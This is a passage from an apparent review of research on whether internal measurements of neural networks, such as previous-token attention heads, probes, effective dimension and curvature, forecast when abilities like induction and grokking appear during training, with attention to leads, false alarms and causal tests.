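The lead is much longer if one part is also useful for something else. Suppose the previous-token head also helps with a separate task, such as predicting common three-word phrases, and that this task alone makes its strength, a, grow at the rate 1 − a. Then a reaches half strength at t = 0.7, and the circuit's output reaches half strength at about t = 5.6. The lead is 4.9 time units, or 88% of the time the output takes to reach half strength. Reducing the other two starting strengths to 0.0001 lengthens the lead to about 9.5.

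In this second case, a would follow the same curve even if the training data contained no repeated sequences. An observer who took a rise in a as a sign of induction would then raise a false alarm. A part that is useful only within the circuit can't cause this kind of false alarm, because it grows only if the other parts do, but it also gives very little warning.

Real induction circuits may fall between the two cases. Singh and colleagues presume that neither head is much use alone. Yet early in training, the first-layer heads in their networks lowered the loss directly, possibly through simpler word-to-word associations, and later stopped doing so. This shows that the heads were useful early on, but not that they were useful for passing on the previous token.

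### Fixing parts of a real circuit

Singh and colleagues trained small networks with two layers of attention heads. Each input showed two labelled handwritten characters, followed by one of them again without its label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network had to find the answer in the input. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, because the network had narrowed the answer down to the two labels it had just seen. Accuracy then rose to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

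To find out what caused the delay, the researchers fixed parts of the computation at ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping. They used a network with only one active head in the second layer:

| Fixed from the start | Behaviour of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer computation | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
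| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth decline |
| Everything needed to find the match | Smooth decline |

Researchers concluded that three parts interact: passing information forward in the first layer, matching, and copying the label. Earlier work had mostly treated the copying step as easy.

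Researchers often use attention to the previous token as a progress measure for induction. But here the network had this attention pattern perfectly from the first step, and the plateau remained. The pattern is only half of what the first layer does, because the head must also pass on information from the token it attends to. A detector based on the pattern could therefore fire long before the ability appeared, without indicating how long the rest of the circuit would take to form.

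Which part causes the delay also depends on the data. The network took longer to learn matching, but not copying, when the data had more kinds of character, while adding labels made copying take much longer but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest using clamped runs, which are much faster than full ones, to predict how a change in the data will affect the timing. Researchers could make this prediction before the full run starts, but only for a circuit they already understand.

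Measuring a single head could be misleading too. In the full network, several second-layer heads became induction heads, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Networks trained with just one second-layer head could also learn the task, whichever head it was, but they learned it later than the full network did.

### In-context learning in linear attention

A product of three parts also appears in a model whose training is simple enough to analyse mathematically. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied attention without the softmax step. Each sequence contains pairs of an input x and an answer y, followed by a new input x_q without its answer. Within a sequence, y is always the same linear function of x, but the function changes between sequences, so the model has to infer it from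 the pairs.

In the simplest version, each head contributes

v(β · k)(q · x_q)

to the prediction. Here β is the average of y times x over the pairs, k and q are the head's key and query vectors, and v is its value weight. Gradient flow gives

τ dv/dt = kᵀMq,  τ dk/dt = vMq,  τ dq/dt = vMᵀk.

The matrix M describes what the model still has to learn. It starts close to Λ², where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each of the three parts changes at a rate proportional to the other two, as in the toy model.

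Many theoretical studies merge the key and query weights into one matrix, which leaves a product of two parts. This doesn't change what a model with enough heads can compute, but it changes the plateau. If the weights start at size ε, the first plateau lasts about

- (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/ε) with merged keys and queries
- τ/(λ₁²ε) with separate ones,

where λ₁ is the largest variance of the inputs in any direction. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with inputs whose variances in four directions were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For ε = 0.01, these formulas give about 24τ for the merged version and 625τ for the separate one. Reducing ε to 0.001 lengthens the first to only 37τ, but the second to 6,250τ.

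The merged model learned the whole task in a single drop in loss. The separate model moved from saddle to saddle and learned the four directions one at a time, starting with the one with the largest variance. During each plateau, the key and query vectors of the head that will grow next turn towards the unlearned direction with the largest variance. Their components along a direction with variance λ grow by a factor of exp(λ²S/τ), where S is the head's value weight added up over time.

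The key and query directions are a poor early signal in the separate model, for the same reason that the squaring neuron gave a short lead. In the example, the head must grow about 190-fold before its component along the second direction shrinks tenfold relative to the first. The time left on the plateau is inversely proportional to the head's size, so by then only about 0.5% of the plateau remains. If ε = 0.01, the plateau ends before the head has turned that far.

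In the theory, a part that becomes useful early can also speed up later learning. In a more realistic version, each head has several pairs of key and query vectors that share one value weight. Once that weight has grown as the head learns one direction, the head's other pairs get a much larger gradient. For the direction with variance 0.3, a new head that starts at 0.01 would need about 1,100τ, while a new pair in a head whose value weight has already grown to 1.3 would need about 39τ to grow from 0.01 to 1.

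Zhang and colleagues saw the effect in simulations with eight directions. With one key-query pair per head, the loss had eight plateaus. With two pairs per head, it had four clear plateaus, and with four pairs, only two. A large value weight is therefore an early sign that a head could learn the next direction quickly, but only if that head still has an unused pair.

Softmax attention showed the same difference in simulations. The loss dropped once when keys and queries were merged and several times when they were separate. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, as in the other networks that move from saddle to saddle.

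### Why keys and queries often come late

Later studies have looked at attention alongside the other parts of a transformer. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) analyses a one-layer model that must recall a token from its input despite misleading noise. All the trainable matrices start at zero. The feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, learns the common noise association first. The value matrix then learns to copy tokens, while the attention head still gives nearly equal weight to every position.

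Small changes in the keys or queries have almost no effect at first, because they affect the output only in combination with each other and with the value weights. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves a version of this for small starting weights. In the first stage, the weights outside the attention block settle into a rank-one structure in time of order log(1/ε), while the query and key weights stay close to their starting size. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) describes the next stage, in which the query and key matrices change and become low-rank while the other weights can be treated as fixed.

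These results extend the distinction between the two cases to a whole transformer. Weights that can capture simple statistics of the text grow first because they lower the loss without depending on attention. An observer would see the loss fall as these weights grow, before the attention pattern changes.

The order can change with the starting weights or the training method. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) studies linear attention whose keys and queries start out aligned with the directions in the data. Training then changes only the strength of each direction, so there is no rotation toward them to detect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses a spectral form of gradient descent that makes all the heads in linear attention learn at the same time, so seeing one head form would not help predict when the next will.

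### Progress in attention during a plateau

Attention can also improve noticeably before the loss falls. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with a single linear attention head to take 16 numbers, repeat the first, and then give the sum of each adjacent pair, modulo 17. Every training step used new examples, so memorisation could not explain a delay.

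The correct solution requires each output position to attend only to the one or two numbers it depends on, so Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention, in absolute value, that went to those numbers. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely fell. Gopalani and Hu did not set a threshold, so these figures don't give an exact lead over the drop in loss, but they show hidden progress over roughly 100 steps.

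To test whether attention controlled the plateau, they multiplied attention to the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 made the network learn sooner, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it learn later. They also took the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions) from a trained network, held them fixed, and retrained the rest. The plateau disappeared, but it remained when they fixed only the final feed-forward layer, or only the embeddings and output layer.

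Some of this hidden progress could have been detected without access to the weights, by counting repeated outputs. Early in training, after about 50 steps, roughly 80% of the network's outputs were the same as the next one, and its internal vectors at different positions were nearly parallel. Both effects weakened as attention improved, while the loss was still almost flat.

The attention measure works during training, but only for someone who knows which positions matter. Those positions are easy to identify when the task is adding neighbouring numbers, and much harder to identify in ordinary language. Repetition is easier to measure in language models, but it may disappear long before a particular ability appears. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight language model, the average similarity between internal vectors fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not link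 that fall to any later ability.

An earlier study, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024), found a similar sequence in a model trained on a different task, filling in missing entries of a matrix. The model copied the placeholder for the missing entries during the plateau, and its heads had clear, task-related attention patterns after the drop. Why attention takes so long to learn on such tasks remains an open question.

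### Attention to grammar before grammatical ability

The clearest case of an attention pattern that is useful early comes from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT models and found that some heads come to focus on a word's syntactic neighbours, such as the verb that an object belongs to. They measured this by using attention to guess which word each word depends on, then checking the guesses against grammatical annotations. They measured grammatical ability by how often a model gave a higher score to the correct sentence in pairs of nearly identical sentences.

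The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Attention to syntactic neighbours rose sharply at the start of this drop, and grammatical accuracy began to rise sharply during the second part of it. The attention pattern therefore appeared at most about 10,000 steps before accuracy rose, or a third of the training up to that rise. The loss, however, fell as soon as the pattern appeared, so the pattern evidently helped the model to fill in words before it helped with the grammar test.

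Chen and colleagues dated each rise to the point where the slope of a curve increased most. Calculating that slope requires measurements from after the point. With their example interval of 5,000 steps, an observer could confirm the signal only after at least half of a 10,000-step lead had passed.

They then tested whether grammatical ability depended on the pattern by adding a penalty for attention to syntactic neighbours. They also rewarded such attention in other models. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

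| Training | Loss | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Pattern penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Pattern penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the attention pattern nor grammatical accuracy showed a clear sudden rise. This supports the view that the pattern causes much of the later ability rather than just preceding it. But accuracy was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have learned some grammar another way. The penalty also discourages attention to words that are useful for reasons other than grammar, which could account for part of the damage.

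When Chen and colleagues suppressed the pattern, their models improved suddenly at around step 6,000, apparently by using a different strategy. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, the pattern could still form, sometimes earlier and more strongly than usual. If they kept it much longer, the sharp rise never came. Lifting the penalty during the change to the other strategy produced the worst models.

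Models with a stronger attention pattern were not better at grammar. Rewarding the pattern left accuracy unchanged, and among normally trained models that differed only in random seed, pattern strength did not correlate with ability. In the rewarded models, grammatical accuracy began to rise before the pattern had levelled off, so the pattern may only need to reach a certain strength for accuracy to improve.

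## Do the leads measured in trained networks survive a change of metric, probe and threshold?

BERT's grammatical attention pattern emerges before its grammatical accuracy improves, but it has no lead when the loss is the measure of behaviour. Other leads may depend just as heavily on the score, probe or threshold researchers chose.

Even a lead that survives a change of metric, probe and threshold may show only that the internal signal appears before behaviour changes. The signal has forecasting skill if it separates runs that will learn soon from those that will learn late or never. To show that the internal structure causes the change in behaviour, researchers have to alter the structure and see whether behaviour changes too.

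### How scoring can create a lead

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that when an ability seems absent in small language models and appears suddenly in larger ones, the jump often comes from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with a probability of about p^L. A smooth rise in p can then look like a sudden rise in accuracy.

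The same arithmetic applies to one network during training. Suppose p rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps and each answer has five digits:

| Step | Probability of getting one digit right | Share of answers with all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 3% |
| 7,500 | 0.75 | 24% |
| 9,000 | 0.90 | 59% |

Now suppose an internal measure equals p at every step, so it has no real lead. It reaches 0.5 at step 5,000, but accuracy does not reach 50% until step 8,706. The apparent lead is 3,706 steps, or 43% of the time accuracy takes to reach 50%. It comes entirely from the scoring and would disappear if answers had one digit.

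Small tests make this worse. When p is 0.4, the network answers about 1% of questions correctly, so the chance that it gets every question wrong on a 100-question test is more than one in three.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump in performance disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. With larger test sets, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

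Some jumps survive a change of score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested language models on two sets of multiple-choice exams throughout training. Even when scored by the probability they gave the correct answer, the models began to improve only after their general training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition networks that differed in random seed, scoring each by its highest loss on any one token. The networks still fell into two clusters under this continuous score.

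These replies show that scoring does not explain every jump, but they do not show that anything internal changed first. To test that, researchers need to recalculate the lead with a continuous score and a large test set. If the continuous score changes as early as the internal measure, the network's outputs would have given the same warning.

### What a probe can find

A probe may also detect information that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses.

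Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the vectors were initialized randomly, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline, such as its score on an untrained network or on one trained on a task that doesn't require the information.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows how much the baseline matters. It examines Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from earlier moves. A linear probe that classifies each square as black, white or empty is right about 75% of the time. This is worse than a baseline that tracks only where each player placed discs and ignores the captures that change their colour. A probe that labels discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, is right 99% of the time, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline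 and a perfect score.

Even a good probe score does not show that the network uses the information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer Othello network represented the board in a form that a linear probe could read but did not use this representation to choose its moves, about 95% of which were legal. The study tracked legal moves during training, but it compared the board probes across models and layers rather than across training steps, so it does not establish whether the board representation appeared before legal play, or how long before.

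Researchers can answer the probe objection by intervening on the network. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) holds fixed the direction that a probe reads, then tests at successive points in training whether intervening along that direction affects the network's output. It reports that information becomes readable before it has a causal effect, as predicted by accounts in which features form before the output layer uses them. Because of this order, a probe can give a longer lead than a test of what the network uses.

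*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) used no trained probes. It studied image generators that had to combine familiar concepts in new ways. Adding or subtracting a concept's direction in the vector that encodes the prompt produced the right images earlier in training than ordinary prompts did. Because the networks generated these images themselves, this is causal evidence that a usable ability can exist before the usual test detects it. But exaggerated prompts also worked at about the same point in training, so a better behavioural test would have revealed the ability about as early.

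### Answers inside a recurrent reasoner

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) compared probes with several baselines on a network with 30 million weights that passed its activations through the same four layers repeatedly. The network answered questions about chains of relationships in an artificial world, and the questions had 40 possible answers. Lam-Muir trained the probes to predict the right answer from activations just before the answer position, using only questions the network had not yet answered correctly.

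| Accuracy | English-like questions | Symbolic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Baseline based on answer frequency | 4.8% | 4.6% |

Random reshuffling rarely produced scores as high as the trained network's (p = 0.013 and p = 0.001). But on English-like questions the probe beat the frequency baseline by only 0.8 percentage points, and only 16 of the 40 answers contributed any correct predictions. The weak-feature account would predict this result, since some information about the answer is present before the network can give it, but the result does not show that the network uses this information.

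Lam-Muir could not measure how the probe's accuracy changed during training, because questions left the test pool once the network answered them correctly, so each checkpoint had a different set. Suppose a probe is right on 10% of the easier questions and 2% of the harder ones, with equal numbers of each, for an average of 6%. If the network then learns all the easier questions, the average falls to 2% even though the network represents the harder ones as it did before. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that covered all 40 answers and stayed in the pool across several checkpoints, but found none.

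The network's behaviour did not settle the question either. On English-like questions, it needed 13,055 passes through the training data to learn chains of three relationships, then only eight more to learn chains of four. The long stage may have prepared the network for longer chains, but during that stage it never got more than three of the 40 four-relationship test questions right, and Lam-Muir does not infer hidden preparation from the timing.

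### Effective dimensions and task difficulty

Billa found that the early collapse in the effective number of dimensions gives a lead on hard tasks but not on easy ones. The measure, called RankMe, starts from the singular values of the network's activations on a task. Dividing each by their total gives shares qᵢ, and RankMe is

exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

Two equal singular values give a RankMe of 2. If one has 90% of the total and the other 10%, it is about 1.4.

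Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A network counted as having learned a task when its accuracy stayed at or above 50% for three checkpoints in a row. In a robustness check on the hard tasks (addition, multiplication and remainders), RankMe reached its low point before the network learned the task in all 54 combinations of task, size and random seed.

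The order changed when Billa measured behaviour by the log-probability of the correct answer. This score crossed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50%. The table gives the share of hard-task cases in which the RankMe low point still came first:

| Share of the total rise in log-probability | Typical accuracy at that point | Network with 405,000 weights | Network with 85 million weights |
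|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0–10% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0–15% | 100% | 22% |
| 75% | 30–65% | 100% | 78% |
| 90% | 50–90% | 100% | 100% |

Billa argues that the early thresholds do not mark a real ability, because the network still gets nearly every answer wrong. That is a good reason to define ability by accuracy, but it does not show that the internal measure gives an earlier warning than the output probabilities. At the 25% threshold, the internal measure never gave an earlier warning. However, an observer could not use these exact log-probability thresholds during training, because they depend on the final value.

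Billa also scored the probes on single tokens but the networks on complete answers, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Just before the smallest network learned to multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers, the probe got 76% of tokens right and the network got 44% of answers right. If its errors were independent, the probe would get all three digits right in 44% of answers, so the difference in scoring could account for this gap. It does not explain the gap on copying five digits, where the probe got 81% of tokens right. By the same calculation, that would give about 35% of complete answers right, but the same network got none right.

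Billa also tested Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on a logical deduction task. RankMe reached its low point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was zero until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps, which matches the number of steps between the recovery and the 24% reading. With the 50% threshold used for the small networks, the lead would be about 142,000 steps.

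A Pythia model with 410 million weights went through the same early collapse, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Treating the collapse as a sign that the ability was coming would have produced a false alarm in this run. The signal also did not predict the order in which networks learned tasks of similar difficulty. Billa's result therefore shows that the collapse comes before the ability but does little to predict it.

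There is no clear evidence that the collapse causes the later change in behaviour either. With one seed, freezing the output layer during the collapse delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer made it appear 8,000 steps earlier. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it. Theories of early alignment and saddle-to-saddle dynamics predict that low-rank structure forms early, which broadly fits the collapse, but they do not predict these leads.

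### Class separation before grokking

Golwala measured how well a network separates inputs with different answers. The average lead of 950 steps used a threshold of 95% accuracy, and another experiment shows how much that threshold matters. Golwala recorded accuracy on unseen questions 200 steps after the internal signal in five runs:

| Lead at the 95% accuracy threshold | Accuracy 200 steps after the signal |
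|---|---|
| 800 steps | 35% |
| 1,200 steps | 32% |
| 700 steps | 37% |
| 2,000 steps | 7% |
| 200 steps | 99% |

With a threshold of 30% accuracy, the lead would be at most 200 steps in four of the five runs. Guessing would give about 1%, so the ability had already developed substantially in those runs. The signal is also a poor predictor of the remaining wait, which ranged from 200 to 2,000 steps.

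The lead shrank when Golwala trained on more of the possible questions. It was 3,400 steps with 20% of them and 500 with 30%. With 40%, the signal came 500 steps after the jump in accuracy, and with 50% it came at the same time. Golwala attributes this to features and accuracy improving together when data are plentiful. But the measure takes its baseline at step 3,000, and the last two networks reached 95% accuracy at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so the detector had almost no chance to give a warning in those two runs.

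Golwala also changed the training settings when the signal appeared. Cutting weight decay tenfold delayed generalisation from an average of about 5,600 steps to 16,300. Cutting the learning rate tenfold stopped two of three networks from generalising within 20,000 steps. The results do not show that class separation causes generalisation, because these changes affect the speed of learning anyway and the experiment did not compare them with the same changes made at other times.

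In some theories, features improve before the output layer uses them. These theories predict this order, but not the size of the lead. Golwala did not test the detector on untouched runs that never generalise, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Curvature on commands and brackets

Xu tested the commutator defect, which measures whether the order of two training updates matters, on two tasks beyond arithmetic. In SCAN, a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the Dyck task, it predicts how deeply nested each bracket is. The alarm fired when the defect exceeded 20 and had reached ten times its early value.

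Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 generalised. In 11 of these, Xu found that the alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before generalisation, a lead of 44% to 97% of the steps taken to generalise. The twelfth had no alarm. In the 15 Dyck runs that generalised, the leads ranged from 200 to 65,000 steps, or 17% to 98% of the steps taken. This is strong evidence that the alarm tends to come before generalisation, but the leads varied too much to give a precise forecast. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm fired at steps 1,000 and 1,500, but the networks generalised at steps 1,800 and 16,000.

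As in modular arithmetic, the lead was a larger fraction of the wait in runs that took longer to generalise. Any signal that appears at about the same early step in every run would show this pattern. If an alarm always fired at step 1,000, its lead would be 50% of a 2,000-step wait and 99% of a 100,000-step wait, but it would not help predict when the network would generalise. On SCAN, the alarms fired between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalisation took between 1,700 and 115,000 steps.

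The lead was shorter when generalisation was defined less strictly. Xu's main analysis required 98% accuracy at three checks in a row, while a later one required only a single reading of 95%. For the same three seeds and learning rate, the average lead fell from about 5,800 steps to 2,000 on SCAN, and from about 4,700 to 800 on Dyck.

Six runs without weight decay served as controls. Xu reports no false positives, but only in the sense that none of the six networks generalised. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require counting how many of them crossed the defect threshold. In the earlier arithmetic runs that never generalised, the defect rose far enough to trigger the alarm.

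Xu's interventions provide some causal evidence. Suppressing the parts of the gradient outside the main directions of training delayed or prevented generalisation on all three types of task. A perturbation that increased the defect cut the time to generalise on Dyck from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. The same kind of perturbation stopped a SCAN network from generalising within its training budget and had no effect in modular arithmetic. The suppressed directions therefore matter for learning, but increasing the defect does not reliably make networks generalise sooner.

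Montanari and Wang's theory also predicts an early change in curvature, but Xu did not test whether the curvature had the form their theory describes.

### Balancing hits and false alarms

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report hits, false alarms and leads together. They tracked the log-probabilities that a modular addition network gave to the correct answers on 100 training questions, and fitted a simple linear model to how these values changed over short stretches of training. Their alarm fired when the linear model's error rose well above its usual level for that run. The method needs only the network's outputs, not access to its weights.

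The test set had five runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs with an alarm in time | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error reaches 5 times its baseline | 100% | 92% | 1,774 steps |
| Error stays above 10 times its baseline for two windows | 80% | 50% | 1,068 steps |
| Error reaches 20 times its baseline | 40% | 25% | Not reported |

Under the middle rule, four of the ten alarms were correct. The 95% confidence interval for its median lead ran from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected none of the grokking runs. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to find periods worth inspecting, not a general predictor. The method has some forecasting skill in one setting, but none of the theories of internal change specifically predicts this.

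### Forecasting when induction appears

The strongest evidence of forecasting skill comes from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which tested whether the previous-token head, the first part of an induction circuit, predicts when a network will be able to continue repeated sequences. The 30 main runs trained the same two-layer transformer on the same artificial language and differed only in random seed. Howe set an alarm to fire when a first-layer head's previous-token attention score reached 0.10, and counted the ability as present when repetition improved the network's predictions by at least 2 nats at two consecutive checks.

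The networks acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training steps taken to acquire the ability. Runs with earlier alarms tended to acquire the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean identical order.

A threshold on the training loss, which Howe chose with hindsight to perform as well as possible, ranked the runs equally well. But its median lead was only 50 steps, because it detected the change when the change was already starting. A high correlation therefore does not show that a signal gives useful warning.

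Howe used 15 runs to turn the alarm into a forecast interval and tested it on the other 15. All 15 test runs acquired the ability within their predicted intervals, which were about 300 steps wide. Without the alarm, an interval based only on the range across all the runs would have been 1,750 steps wide.

Howe then fixed the rule and recorded it publicly before testing it on new runs, though in the project's own code repository rather than with an independent registry. The rule was correct in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and in nine of ten runs with a new artificial language.

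In public language models, too, the previous-token head forms before the ability to use repetition. After about 1.1 billion tokens of training, the previous-token score in the Pythia models had reached 0.37, but repetition improved predictions by only 0.02 nats. By the next public checkpoint, the improvement was 9.7 nats. OLMo-2 also had the head but not the ability after 1 billion tokens. This is clearer evidence of order than Olsson and colleagues had. But each configuration has only one public run, and the checkpoints are far apart, so these models cannot be used to test whether the head predicts differences between runs.

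The theory that treats attention circuits as products of several parts predicts this order. With three parts that start at 0.01, a detector that fires at 0.1 leads by about 9% of the wait. Howe's 15% is similar, although the attention score and the strength in the theory are on different scales.

### Blocked runs and false alarms

Howe measured false alarms by training networks that could not acquire the ability. Ten trained on data with no repeated sequences, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction circuit. None of the 15 set off the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but the head had no other use in this language.

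Howe therefore built a second language, in which the previous token also helped to predict the next one. The alarm went off in all ten networks with induction blocked, between steps 650 and 4,400. The theory predicts this false alarm for a part that is useful on its own.

A combined alarm solved this problem by firing only when the previous-token score was high and the network had also begun to improve slightly on repeated sequences. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten ordinary runs, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the networks acquired the ability, and the median lead was 1,900 steps. Using the slight improvement alone would have caused brief early alarms in two of these runs. Because the combined alarm depends partly on behaviour, it does not show that internal measurements alone are enough.

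Zero false alarms in ten blocked runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 26%. The suitable alarm gave no false alarms in any of the 33 blocked runs that Howe trained, and treating them as one group lowers this limit to about 9%. These runs were blocked by missing data or a missing layer, and a network that fails for another reason, such as a poor learning rate, might give a different signal.

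Howe's experiments show, for one ability, that the head forms before the ability appears and helps forecast it. They do not show that the head causes the ability, because Howe did not intervene on the head in otherwise normal runs. Olsson and colleagues provide better evidence of causation, from separate experiments in which they supplied the previous-token information directly.

### A lead that stays in proportion

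The 975-step lead changed when training ran at a different speed. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But the ratio of the alarm time to the time the ability appeared changed little. Across 80 runs, its median was 0.843 and it ranged from 0.739 to 0.898, so the lead was usually about 16% of the time the ability took to appear.

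Howe used this to make a new forecast that the ability would appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 10,000, the ability would be expected between steps 11,100 and 13,600. The forecast was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate.

Theories based on gradient flow predict part of this pattern, because in them a lower learning rate slows every event equally. They do not explain why the ratio also stays similar across languages and batch sizes, or why it is near 0.84. Howe suggests that different patterns in the data compete for the gradient, but has not tested this. The ratio may also depend on the alarm threshold of 0.10, since a different threshold would change the alarm times.

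### Where Howe's forecasts failed

The other half of Howe's study used 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. In ordinary digit runs, a forecast based on several internal measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. It produced no alarms in the blocked runs.

That forecast failed on runs in which interventions had changed the usual relationship between the weight norm and generalisation. The norm alone gave a median lead of zero in these runs, as we would expect of a measure that tracks the progress of training but not what the network has learned. The combined forecast also failed, because the norm-related measures that had helped it avoid false alarms were no longer related to generalisation in the usual way.

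A probe of the network's internal features still gave a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps but was prone to false alarms in other experiments. Howe then combined the probe with the range of norms at which earlier experiments had shown generalisation to be possible. This version kept a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay. It worked because Howe already knew how the norm affected these networks. Thresholds fitted to modular arithmetic did not work on digits, and those fitted to digits did not work on modular arithmetic.

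On modular arithmetic, no method kept false alarms to 5% of blocked runs. Some blocked networks had already formed the structure the detectors were built to find, and they gave stronger signals than successful networks did before generalising. This is consistent with the theory of competing circuits, in which a generalising circuit can exist without controlling the output.

Another measure, which needed no labelled answers, at first seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps. When Howe tested it on new runs, it gave false alarms for networks that never generalised. In the original runs, it had mostly been detecting which networks had received an intervention.
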